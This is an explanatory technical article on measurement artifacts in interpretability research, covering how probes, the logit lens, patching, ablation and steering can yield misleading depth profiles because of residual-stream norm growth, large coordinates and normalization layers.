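# Measurement artifacts in claims about where neural networks compute

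## What a claim about location means and how it is measured

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or part of one) by passing vectors of numbers through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside that stack, and much of their work ends in a location claim, a statement that a network stores, computes or uses something, such as a fact, a signal of deception or a goal, at particular layers or components. The evidence is usually a depth profile, a curve of some score against layer number, and researchers usually infer that the thing is located where the curve peaks. Sometimes the curve peaks because the measuring method responds more strongly at some depths than at others. Such a peak is a measurement artifact, and it can mislead practical work too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and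 colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes localization as a standard first step before steering a model, probing it or editing its knowledge.

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model continues with "Paris". Nothing in the prompt mentions Paris, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, which raises the question of which ones. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) opens with the general version: "Where does a large language model store its facts?" This question is ambiguous because "where" can refer to several different things that experiments can measure.

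### The residual stream

Most current language models share one design, the pre-norm transformer. Two equations describe it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(N(h(l)))

logits = W_U N(h(L))

Here h(l) is the residual stream, the vector the model keeps at each token position as layer l begins. The L layers are numbered from 0 to L − 1, and h(0) is the vector the model looks up for the input token. The function f_l is everything layer l computes, including attention, which fetches information from other positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. N is a normalization layer (LayerNorm or RMSNorm), which rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters a layer or the output step. W_U is the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. It turns the final vector into a score for each token, called a logit, and the model gives tokens with higher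 logits a higher probability of coming next.

The first equation combines two steps. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) write them separately: attention takes a normalized copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream, and then the MLP does the same with the result. They define a layer's contribution as the difference h(l+1) − h(l). The sum of h(0) and all these differences is exactly h(L).

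Inspecting each layer's term in that sum is not enough to locate a computation. The terms are not independent, because f_l takes as input everything the earlier layers added. N also rescales the whole sum before W_U is applied, so a term's effect on the output depends on the size of all the others. Many papers leave N out of their equations. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call it nonessential for their analysis, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, drop it for simplicity. Omitting N does little harm in a description of how information flows, but it matters more in a comparison of layer 5 with layer 40, because the residual stream usually grows with depth.

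### Four meanings of "where"

A claim that Paris is "at layer l" could mean any of these:

- The information can be read from h(l).
- A component at layer l writes it into the residual stream.
- The output depends on the state at layer l.
- Changing the weights at layer l changes the answer.

Experiments on simple facts like the Eiffel Tower example give a different answer for each meaning. Geva and colleagues studied the last token of the subject's name in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They turned the vector there into a list of its 50 top-scoring tokens and measured the share related to the subject. That share rose through the layers to nearly half, so by the first meaning the information is clearest in the late layers. To find what had put it there, they set the outputs of a run of early MLPs to zero, which cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention cut it by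 less than 30%, so by the second meaning the location is the early MLPs.

Meng and colleagues tested the third meaning in the same model by damaging the subject's name and restoring one internal state at a time. At the last subject token, restoration helped most at layer 15. States in the last layers at the prompt's final token were also influential. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the fourth meaning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by changing the weights of one MLP at a time to rewrite facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. At every layer they tried except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability.

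The four answers are therefore late, early, layer 15 and then the end, and almost anywhere. GPT-J is a different model and all these figures are averages over many facts, so nobody has shown all four for a single sentence in a single network. One study comes close, using the Eiffel Tower example. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited weights in layers 3–10 of Gemma-2-2B so that it placed the tower in Rome. They then compared the model before and after the edit using a dictionary of features, which are recurring patterns in the MLPs' activity. New features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7–10, and another group appeared late in the network at the final token. The features that disappeared, several of them plainly about Paris, were concentrated at the final token in layers 15–25. This doesn't show that the original fact was stored in layers 3–10, because the researchers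 chose which layers to edit. They also didn't refit the dictionary, and it described the edited model less well than the original.

The second meaning is itself ambiguous, because a component can write only part of an answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and added up what all the MLP layers promote at the output. The top fifty tokens include Niger, Georgia, Zimbabwe and Haiti, but not France. The MLPs promote country names in general, whatever the subject. "The MLPs write the country" is therefore true of this prompt only if it means that they promote countries as a category.

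The difference between what can be read from a network and what the network depends on is clearest when researchers test both on the same network. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) covers small models that match opening and closing brackets, a task whose correct procedure is known. Researchers could read three quantities from inside the models: nesting depth, a distance, and which bracket was most recently left open. Deleting the directions that carried the first two barely affected performance, but blocking the attention link that carried the third destroyed it.

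*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) found a similar pattern in how Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model, represents a conversation partner's expertise. Expertise was most readable at layer 8, where a classifier picked the correct level out of four 79% of the time. Transplanting the expertise difference at layer 8 moved a late readout by 0.01 on a scale where 1 is complete transfer, while transplanting it at layer 36 moved the readout by 0.86.

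### Five ways of measuring

Five methods produce most of the depth profiles in the literature.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on vectors h(l) from many texts labeled for some property. Its accuracy at each layer shows how well the property can be read from that layer's vectors.

The logit lens takes h(l) from a single text and computes W_U N(h(l)), skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score for every vocabulary token, so a researcher can see at which layer "Paris" becomes the highest-scoring token.

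Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and copies the state at one layer and position from the first run into the second. The measurement is the change in the second run's output, often given as a fraction of the gap between the two runs' original outputs.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or an average during a single run and measures how much performance drops. A small drop does not prove that the component does nothing, because other parts of the network may carry the same information.

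Steering adds a direction v, scaled by a strength α, to h(l) while the model generates text. The measured result is a change in behavior, such as a change in how often the model refuses a request.

These definitions vary between papers. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes the output normalization in the logit lens, as above. The formulas in the two surveys, by Barez and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, omit it and apply the unembedding directly to h(l).

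None of these five methods changes the model's weights. The first two test what information can be read from the model's activations. Patching, ablation and steering test whether the model's output depends on that information, although the vector added in steering may produce a state the model never reaches by itself. Finding out what writes the information requires combining methods, as Geva and colleagues did when they removed MLPs in early layers and read the residual stream in later ones.

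Zhang and colleagues rank patching and ablation as "strong" causal methods and probing as "weak", and they class the logit lens as only correlational. That ranking is sound, but it concerns whether an effect at one layer is causal, not whether a score of 0.4 means the same thing at layer 10 as at layer 30.

### Contribution and sensitivity

The central problem fits in a simplified formula:

measured score at l = true contribution at l × sensitivity of the method at l + noise

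Zhang and colleagues give the standard first-order approximation for small interventions, in which the change in the output is roughly the change made to a state multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that state. The same change therefore produces different scores at two layers with different slopes. A method's sensitivity profile is the curve of its response to one standard disturbance at each layer.

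Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has four layers which contribute equally to some answer, and ignore noise for the moment.

| Layer | True contribution | Sensitivity | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The depth profile has a clear peak at layer 3. A paper could report that half of the total effect (6 out of 12) is there, when the true share is a quarter. Unequal sensitivity can also hide a real peak. If the true contributions were 4, 2, 1 and 2 with the same sensitivities, the scores would be 2, 2, 3 and 3. Layer 1, which contributes the most, would tie for the lowest score, and layer 3, which contributes the least, would tie for the highest.

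Averaging over a thousand prompts reduces the noise but doesn't change the sensitivities, so the false peak remains, with very small error bars. The scores alone are not enough to recover the contributions, because the table has four measurements and eight unknowns, so sensitivity has to be measured separately. Even then, dividing the scores by sensitivity amplifies errors where sensitivity is very low. An error of 0.2 in the score at layer 1 becomes an error of 0.4 in the estimated contribution, compared with less than 0.1 at layer 3.

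The formula leaves out some complications. Sensitivity can depend on the direction and size of the disturbance as well as the layer. When two layers hold copies of the same information, there may be no single correct contribution for either.

Differences in activation size can look like differences in how a network represents information at different depths, as one published correction shows. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe at each layer, added random noise to the activations, and recorded the smallest noise level that pushed accuracy on a two-way task below 60%. Late layers needed 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. A later paper from the same research program, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), repeated the comparison after rescaling activations to a common size, and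 the ratio fell to about 2. Most of the original difference arose because late layers have larger activations, which a fixed amount of noise disturbs less. The later paper does not treat the remaining factor of 2 as established, because rescaling equalizes the size of the activations but not the shape of their distribution. Raw scores remain usable for comparisons within a layer.

### Artifacts and misread effects

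A useful test for an artifact is whether the difference between layers remains after a change that doesn't affect the network. For example, if the saved activations from layer 12 are doubled and the probe is retrained, the probe can be exactly as accurate as before, but it tolerates twice as much noise. Any claim about layer 12 that relies on the raw noise level therefore depends partly on the scale of the activations.

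Other differences pass the test but are still misinterpreted. The edits by Hase and colleagues changed GPT-J's answers, but this does not mean that the fact was stored wherever an edit worked, which would put it in nearly every layer at once. Likewise, if later layers amplify what layer 15 writes, layer 15 has a large influence on the output but does not necessarily hold more information than layer 14.

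Many published curves mix the two, including Okamoto and Sarti's. Their patch adds the difference between a source state and a target state, which turns the target state into the source state. Patching at the readout layer itself therefore had to give a score near 1, and it did (1.01), so some rise toward the end is built into the procedure. They also tried random vectors of matching length and saw no comparable rise, so a disturbance of that size is not enough to produce it. But a random vector does not carry the source state forward, so this control cannot show whether the score rises because the model starts using expertise at that layer or because fewer layers remain to overwrite the patch. The near-zero score at layer 8 is good evidence that a readable signal had little effect on the readout when patched there, but the score at layer 36 is weaker evidence that anything begins at that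 depth.

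## Activation size grows with depth

The norm of the residual stream (its length as a vector) grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model that Geva et al. and Meng et al. used to study factual knowledge. The growth is close to exponential between layers 5 and 41, where the norm increases by a factor of about 4.9 (1.045^36). At the same rate over all 48 layers, it would increase by a factor of about 8.3 (1.045^48).

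A disturbance of fixed size therefore matters less the later it is added. If the stream's norm grows from 100 at the first layer to 830 at the last, adding a vector of length 10 changes the stream by 10% at the first layer and by 1.2% at the last. A researcher who adds a vector of the same length at every layer and measures the damage could find the last layers about eight times as robust as the first, even if every layer represents the information equally well.

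The growth curve differs between models, so anyone comparing layers has to measure the norms in the model they are studying. In GPT-2 small the norm grows faster than exponentially, while in some models from the research group EleutherAI it shrinks over part of the depth. The norm at the first token of a text follows a different curve from the rest and grows very fast in early layers, so it can distort any average that includes it. Some developers design their models to prevent this growth. The architecture in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales the stream by one over the square root of the number of attention and MLP steps added so far. This keeps the norm roughly constant if the steps add independent vectors of equal size, though the developers still saw quite small norms in early layers.

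### Why the stream gets longer

Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, and the stream's norm usually grows as a result. If the vectors are equal in size, the norm grows with the square root of the number of layers when they are independent, and linearly when they all point the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes roughly linear growth of this kind early in training. Exponential growth requires layers to add larger vectors as the norm increases.

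The total growth alone can't distinguish these cases. A square-root law predicts total growth of 6.9 times (the square root of 48), not far from the observed 8.3. The middle of the network is more informative, because the law predicts growth of 2.9 times between layers 5 and 41, while the observed growth is 4.9 times.

Later layers may write larger vectors because, under normalization, it is easier to overshadow an old feature than to cancel it. To cancel a feature, a layer must write the feature's exact negative into the residual stream. But the layer receives only a normalized copy of the stream, so it has no direct information about the feature's original size. It doesn't need this information to write new features slightly larger than the old ones, which makes the old ones relatively smaller. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a related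 derivation in which L independent vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length about √L, so the next layer must write a vector of about that length to overwrite the sum.

The weights of GPT-2 XL fit this account. The attention matrices that write to the stream grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When researchers fed the MLPs random inputs of a standard size, the outputs of layers 30–43 also grew at the observed rate. The weights therefore produce much of the growth, although this doesn't show why training arrived at such weights. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead proposes that the growth gives each layer information about its depth. Across 16 language models, the learned weights of the normalization layers changed with depth, and about 99% of their dimensions followed a shared trajectory. That pattern fits both explanations, since larger normalization weights could also be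 how layers write larger vectors.

Under either explanation, a longer vector is not evidence of more information. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes, each layer reads a normalized input, so its computation depends far more on the residual stream's direction than on its size.

### Noise and robustness

Reblitz-Richardson ran the noise test described earlier, from *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, on OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model with published checkpoints from throughout training. The probes separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, using 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy was about 95% by training step 4,000 and stayed there through step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson measured noise tolerance instead because accuracy could no longer reveal changes in the representation.

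The noise levels were 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. At step 36,000, the probes failed at an average level of 10 in the late layers and 1.4 in the early ones. At step 10,000, the averages were 44 and 3, a ratio of nearly 15 and the largest in the study. The root-mean-square (RMS) size of the activations, which is the typical size of one coordinate, increased nearly eightfold, from about 0.13 in early layers to about 1.0 in late ones. Noise of 0.3 is therefore more than twice the size of a typical early coordinate but less than a third of a typical late one.

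When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to an RMS of 1, the late/early ratio stayed between 1.8 and 3.1. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, the layers no longer ranked in the order late, middle, early.

The remaining factor of about 2 could still reflect the shape of the activations, meaning how their variance is spread over different directions. Suppose two layers each have 100 directions and an RMS of 1. In layer A, every direction has variance 1. In layer B, one direction has variance 90.1 and the other 99 have variance 0.1 each, so the total is the same. Suppose also that in both layers the two classes of sentence lie two standard deviations apart along one direction, which in layer B is one of the 99 with low variance. The gap is 2 in layer A but only 0.63 in layer B. Noise of equal strength in all directions therefore hides the gap in layer B at about a third of the level needed in layer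 A, even though the classes are equally distinct relative to the natural variation along that direction.

A stricter test would whiten the activations before adding noise, rescaling each direction separately so that all have equal variance. Reblitz-Richardson proposes this test but did not run it. It would need many more sentences, because 480 are too few to estimate the variance in every direction of a model this size. The noise scale is also coarse, since neighboring levels differ by a factor of about 3, which is more than the effect in question.

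Raw noise levels are the right measure when the real disturbance has a fixed absolute size. If an engineer rounds every activation in the network to the nearest 0.5, the early layers will be affected more, as the raw scores predict. Reblitz-Richardson mentions resistance to adversarial attack and stability under fine-tuning as other uses for the raw measure.

Reblitz-Richardson also recommends raw scores for comparing the same layer at different checkpoints, but the study's data are evidence against doing so. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average raw score fell from 18.3 to 4.7, while the rescaled score rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. Most of the apparent loss of robustness during training was therefore a change in activation size.

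Comparisons between fine-tuned copies of a model have the same problem. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies on different texts, and the copy trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" tolerated the least noise. Its activations were about 10% smaller on average. In a later reanalysis, rescaling to account for activation size removed about two-thirds of the gap in noise tolerance, and the rest was barely distinguishable from zero. Raw scores are safest for comparing two properties at one layer of one model, where the activations are necessarily the same size.

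### Raw coefficients and relative dose

Steering has the same problem with units. Researchers can state the strength of an addition αv as the raw coefficient α or as a relative dose, the length of the addition divided by the length of the stream:

dose = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides by the average norm at the layer, while Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale each addition by the steered token's norm. The choice usually makes little difference. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports the norms at the last token of 5,918 question–answer pairs. From layer 3 onward, the standard deviation of these norms was at most 8.5% of the mean in the four main models and at most 14.6% across all eight.

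With a v of length 1 and α = 10, the relative dose in the earlier example falls from 0.10 at the first layer to 0.012 at the last. A sweep over layers at a fixed coefficient therefore also varies the relative dose, and steering may seem to stop working in late layers only because that dose has become negligible. Many researchers, however, don't fix the length of v but set it to the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of texts at each layer. That difference often grows along with the stream, so v may offset some of the stream's growth even at a fixed coefficient, but researchers have to measure how much.

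If v is perpendicular to the stream, a relative dose of 0.2 turns the stream by about 11 degrees and a dose of 1 turns it by 45. Equal relative doses give equal turns, so relative dose is a sensible standard if later layers respond mainly to direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the turn from the change in length. Changing the length with the angle fixed had little effect on task performance but a large effect on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is to a language model.

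In an audit titled *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models toward concepts such as Paris and measured whether related words became more probable. They compared model sizes rather than layers, but their comparison depends on the same correction, dividing by the norm. With raw units, a fixed layer and coefficient, and a score based on one token, the effect of steering rose steadily in the Qwen3 family from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which looked like an ability that emerges with scale. But the same raw coefficient added between 12% and 27% of the stream's norm, depending on the model.

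Correcting the units, the score, or the choice of layer and strength was enough to make the trend statistically non-significant. With the better score but raw units and a fixed layer, the steering effect still rose by 0.22 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.02 to 0.62). In the main corrected analysis, it rose by 0.31 (−0.11 to 0.73). The estimated slope did not shrink, and Wu and colleagues say they cannot rule out a moderate rise. The audit shows that the original trend was poor evidence for emergence, but it does not show that size makes no difference.

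Studies that used equal doses also disagree about the depth at which steering has the most effect. Wu and colleagues found that steering worked best about 80% of the way through the network. That was the deepest of the three options in their main analysis, but a separate sweep that went to 90% also peaked late. Raj gave four models a dose of 0.20 at seven depths and measured how much steering one behavior, such as flattery, changed another, such as refusal. This effect peaked at about 42% depth. Raj measured choices between two answers, while Wu and colleagues measured the probability of words like "Eiffel", which steering near the output can raise more directly.

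### When relative dose misleads

Xenos and colleagues write that their relative strength has the same meaning at every layer and in every model, which is true geometrically. But Wu and colleagues caution that equal norms do not guarantee equal effects, and results near the output support this caution.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered Gemma-2-2B along 100 directions linked to refusal and recorded the smallest coefficient for each that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Steering reached that threshold for 88 of the directions at layer 20 and 73 at layer 22. At layer 24, two layers before the output, it produced so much incoherent text that the researchers excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute this to the activation norm, which was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficient produced a push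 about 2.5 times as large.

This explanation works only if the coefficient multiplies the layer's norm, a step missing from the steering formula in Khan and colleagues' paper. Without that step, the addition would have been a smaller fraction of the stream at layer 24 and should, if anything, have done less damage. If the step was included, the addition was the same size relative to the stream at both layers, yet the results were still very different. In Gemma-2-9B, at layer 36 of 42, 46 of 100 directions failed to reach the threshold at any coefficient tried. If Khan and colleagues are right about the scaling, the same rule made the addition too large at one deep layer and too small at another.

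Relative dose can also create an artifact, because the norm includes everything in the stream, relevant or not. Suppose that at an early layer the states for refusing and complying are 10 apart and the norm is 100. By a late layer the norm is 800. Either everything has grown eightfold, including the gap, which is now 80, or one large component unrelated to refusal has grown and the gap is still 10.

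| | Early layer | Late layer, everything grew | Late layer, one component grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual norm | 100 | 800 | 800 |
| Gap between refusing and complying | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Raw addition of 10, in gaps | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Relative dose of 0.1, in gaps | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The relative dose is the fair comparison if every component of the activation grew. If only one component grew, the raw addition is the fair comparison, and the relative dose is eight times too strong at the late layer. That could make late layers look unusually easy to steer, or unusually fragile if the generated text becomes incoherent.

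Wu and colleagues found that in the Qwen3 models they tested, the average difference in activations between texts with and without a concept was 12–27% of the residual stream's norm. A relative dose of 1, which equals the stream's norm, is therefore roughly four to eight times that difference. They found that the effect peaks at low to intermediate doses, then falls as the output degrades.

The gap between classes could serve as the unit instead, but at layers where the model barely distinguishes the classes, the measured gap is mostly noise. It is better to try a wide range of strengths at every layer and compare each layer's best result. The choice of unit then only relabels the horizontal axis, provided the range includes every layer's peak. In Gemma-2-9B, the range was too narrow to include the peak at layer 36.

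### Large coordinates and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity seems to avoid all these problems, because it depends only on the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Doubling either vector doesn't change their cosine similarity, but enlarging a single coordinate does, and some coordinates in language models are very large. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas in Llama-3-8B the largest values rise gradually to only 30–40 in the final layers. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in those layers.

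In an invented example, a vector has one coordinate at 100 and 767 others at either 1 or −1. If the next layer keeps the large coordinate and replaces all the others with unrelated values, the cosine similarity between the two layers is about 0.93. If the next layer instead cuts the large coordinate to 10 and leaves the others unchanged, the similarity is only 0.58. From these numbers, a researcher would conclude that the first change was minor and the second drastic. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves for image models that similarity approaches 1 as the shared coordinate grows.

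A few very large activations can create false stages in a depth profile. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that the largest activations occur in a few fixed coordinates at particular tokens. These activations appear in the first layers, stay nearly constant through most of the middle layers and shrink at the end. At those tokens, a curve of similarity between neighboring layers would show little change in the middle and an abrupt change on either side, almost regardless of how the other coordinates changed.

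Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the distortion by splitting cosine similarity into the contribution of each coordinate. Pairs of randomly chosen tokens in GPT-2's final layer had an average similarity of 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates accounted for about 97% of it. In two layers of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%. Large coordinates also affected which tokens looked alike. With one coordinate removed from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained less than 3% of the variance in the old ones.

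To correct for this, they standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Earlier work had found that the last layers of such models hardly matched human judgments of word similarity, which suggested that the network lost word meanings near the output. After standardization, the match improved and representation quality held up across all layers, so the apparent loss at depth had come largely from a few coordinates.

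Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that the ones that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones whose removal most changed the model's predictions. But *A Refined Analysis* summarizes evidence that models use their largest activations as important bias terms, constant values that later computations rely on. Deleting these coordinates from a running model may therefore disrupt its computations, while standardizing saved activations for a comparison does not.

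## How normalization layers change what a component appears to contribute

Normalization layers rescale the whole residual stream before anything uses it, so the effect of one component's output depends on everything else in the stream. Removing a component therefore also changes the scale of everything that remains.

### The derivative of RMSNorm

RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common normalization layers, computes

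N(h)_i = γ_i h_i / s, where s = √((1/d) Σ h_j²)

Here d is the number of coordinates, s is their root-mean-square size, and γ_i is a weight the model learns for each coordinate. Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. LayerNorm does nearly the same thing after subtracting the mean of the coordinates.

Adding a small disturbance δ to h changes coordinate i of the output by approximately

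(γ_i / s) × (δ − h (h·δ) / ‖h‖²)_i

The term subtracted from the disturbance δ is the part of δ parallel to the stream h. The formula removes this part because lengthening h without turning it leaves N(h) unchanged. It then divides the rest of δ by the stream's current size.

Take h = (3, 4) with both weights equal to 1, so that s is about 3.54. Adding (0.3, 0.4), which is parallel to h, doesn't change the output. Adding (−0.4, 0.3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to h, changes the output by about that vector divided by 3.54. If h were (30, 40), adding the same perpendicular vector would have about a tenth of the effect. This is why a disturbance of fixed size usually has less effect in late layers, where the stream vector is longer.

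### Landed writes

One proposed correction, called landed writes, multiplies each component's output by the factor γ_i / s that the next normalization layer applies. In Mistral 7B, this factor averages 176 for a small write in attention layer 2 and 5.8 for one in layer 31. By this measure, the same write has about 30 times as much impact in layer 2 as in layer 31.

The measurement is consistent with the residual stream growing with depth, but the conclusion about impact doesn't follow. As the author acknowledges in a note on implementation, the normalized vector is a temporary copy that only the next component reads, and the model adds that component's output to the unscaled stream. Later components therefore read the same contribution at different scales.

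Suppose s is 0.01 early in a network and 0.5 at the output, and all the weights γ_i are 1. Normalization scales an early write of 0.001 to 0.1 for the next layer but to 0.002 at the output, where a write of 0.001 from the last layer also becomes 0.002. Any advantage of the early write therefore has to come from what the layers in between do with it. Landed writes do not measure that, and the author calls the method "causally naive".

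The method also omits the write's effect on the normalization scale s, which is the second half of the derivative. A small write parallel to the residual stream can therefore have a large size after rescaling without changing the next layer's input. Components that feed the same normalization layer at the same token share the same s, so among them the correction only reweights the coordinates by the learned gains γ_i.

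### A false gap in a steering curve

Normalization can also make a layer look unimportant. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve math performance, one layer at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3 on six benchmarks without steering, 35.5 with a vector at layer 22, and 38.2 with one at layer 25, but only about 21 with one at layer 23 or 24. These scores make layers 23 and 24 look as if they matter little for mathematical reasoning.

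To find out why the layer-24 vector did worse than the layer-25 vector, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at several points between the two layers' MLPs. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input normalization did roughly as well as the original layer-25 vector. Steering could therefore work almost immediately after layer 24, and the layer-24 vector did worse because it first had to pass through that normalization layer.

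The experiment, which tested only layer 24, identifies the step responsible but not the part of that step. The cause could be the division by s or small weights on the coordinates that matter. The gap also depends heavily on how the model generates text. The scores above come from random sampling, where the shortfall was about 15 points. When the model always chose its most probable token, layers 23 and 24 scored 31.4 and 33.4, against 37.1 at layer 22, a shortfall of about 4 to 6 points.

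### Direct logit attribution

The final residual vector is a sum of component outputs, so it is tempting to split the final logit the same way. Direct logit attribution does this by treating s as a constant. The attribution of a component that wrote c, for token t, is

W_U[t] · (γ ⊙ c) / s

where W_U[t] is the token's row of the unembedding, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and s comes from the intact run. Apart from constant terms, the attributions of all the components add up exactly to the logit. But they predict the effect of removing a component only if s stays the same, and it usually doesn't.

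Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to the residual stream and another writes (0, 4), so the final residual vector is (3, 4). The normalization layer divides this vector by its root mean square, 3.54, and the logit is the sum of the two normalized coordinates, 7 / 3.54 = 1.98. The first component's attribution is 3 / 3.54 = 0.85. Removing that component leaves (0, 4), whose root mean square is 2.83, so the new logit is 4 / 2.83 = 1.41. The logit drops by 0.57, about a third less than the attribution, because removing the component also reduces the divisor.

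| Component removed | Attribution, s held fixed | Real drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| (0, 4) | 1.13 | 0.57 |

Attribution gives the second component a third more credit than the first, but removing either one lowers the logit by the same amount. The attributions add up to the whole logit, 1.98, while the two drops add up to only 1.13, because normalization scales up the remaining component after each removal. Using the derivative to estimate the effect of removing the first component gives a drop of only 0.14, because the derivative describes only the first small step away from (3, 4).

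*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that the final rescaling is about the same for every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention step) while the model generates a given token. The rescaling therefore doesn't change how attributions rank heads at that token, although it varies from one token to the next. It can change how ablation scores rank heads, because the new value of s depends on which head is removed.

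OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 need a further correction because they normalize each attention or MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, instead of normalizing the input. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* reports that contributions to a refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B added up to 3.05 instead of 1, because the calculation used the outputs before that normalization. The study's automatic check had passed this result because it required only a total of at least 0.90. Each normalization layer divides by the size of its own input, so the error can vary with depth, and the uncorrected method favors layers with large raw outputs.

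Dividing a score by a baseline is also called normalization, and it too can change where a computation appears to happen. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that write the answer when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, tracks a long series of coin flips. They subtracted one head's output from the residual stream and used the logit lens to measure how far the predicted token's probability fell at that layer. Almost all the top-scoring heads were in the last two or three layers. When each fall was divided by the token's original probability at that layer, the top heads were mainly in layers 20–26. When heads were scored by the raw logit of their own output instead, the strongest were mainly in the first layer.

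Li and colleagues prefer the divided score because the predicted token climbs from beyond 10,000th place to the top ten in roughly layers 20–26. But that ranking also comes from the logit lens, so its agreement with the divided score isn't independent evidence. The divided score also measures a fall relative to its starting value, so a fall from 0.001 to 0.0002 gets the same score, 0.8, as a fall from 0.9 to 0.18. The highest score was about 0.06 for randomly chosen tokens and about 0.8 for the tokens the model predicted. This difference is good evidence that the selected heads matter for the predicted tokens, but it doesn't show which of the three scores gives the right depth.

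### Self-repair through normalization

When researchers remove a component, the output often changes less than its attribution predicts. This is self-repair. Later layers cause some of it, but the final normalization can cause it without any help from them. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for a head with no attention or MLP step after it:

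change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in the head's attribution

Here s and s′ are the final normalization factors before and after the ablation. If removing the head shortens the stream, s/s′ is greater than 1, and the first term raises any positive logit. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shortens the stream by 5%. The new logit is 9.5 / 0.95 = 10, so the ablation shows no effect.

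Removing a single last-layer head can realistically shorten the residual stream by about 5%. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this happens because components that favor the correct token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one shortens their sum. They measured one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its attribution was highest. The stream became shorter on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. For another last-layer head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token. Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so only normalization could have caused this.

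Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, their term for its attribution with s held fixed. This figure doesn't describe an average token, because they used only the top 2% of tokens for each head, where the head's output is most likely to align with the rest of the stream. They also capped the percentage for each token between 0 and 100, because dividing by small direct effects produced extreme values. Capping can raise the average. If rescaling offset 60% of the effect on one token and added 60% to it on another, the true average would be zero, but the capped average would be 30%.

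Rushing and Nanda say the figure shows only that the effect exists, not precisely how large it is. They also note that it could partly mean the rescaling exceeds the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere they describe it as up to 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair offset 60% of a head's direct effect, rescaling equal to 30% of the direct effect would account for half of the self-repair.

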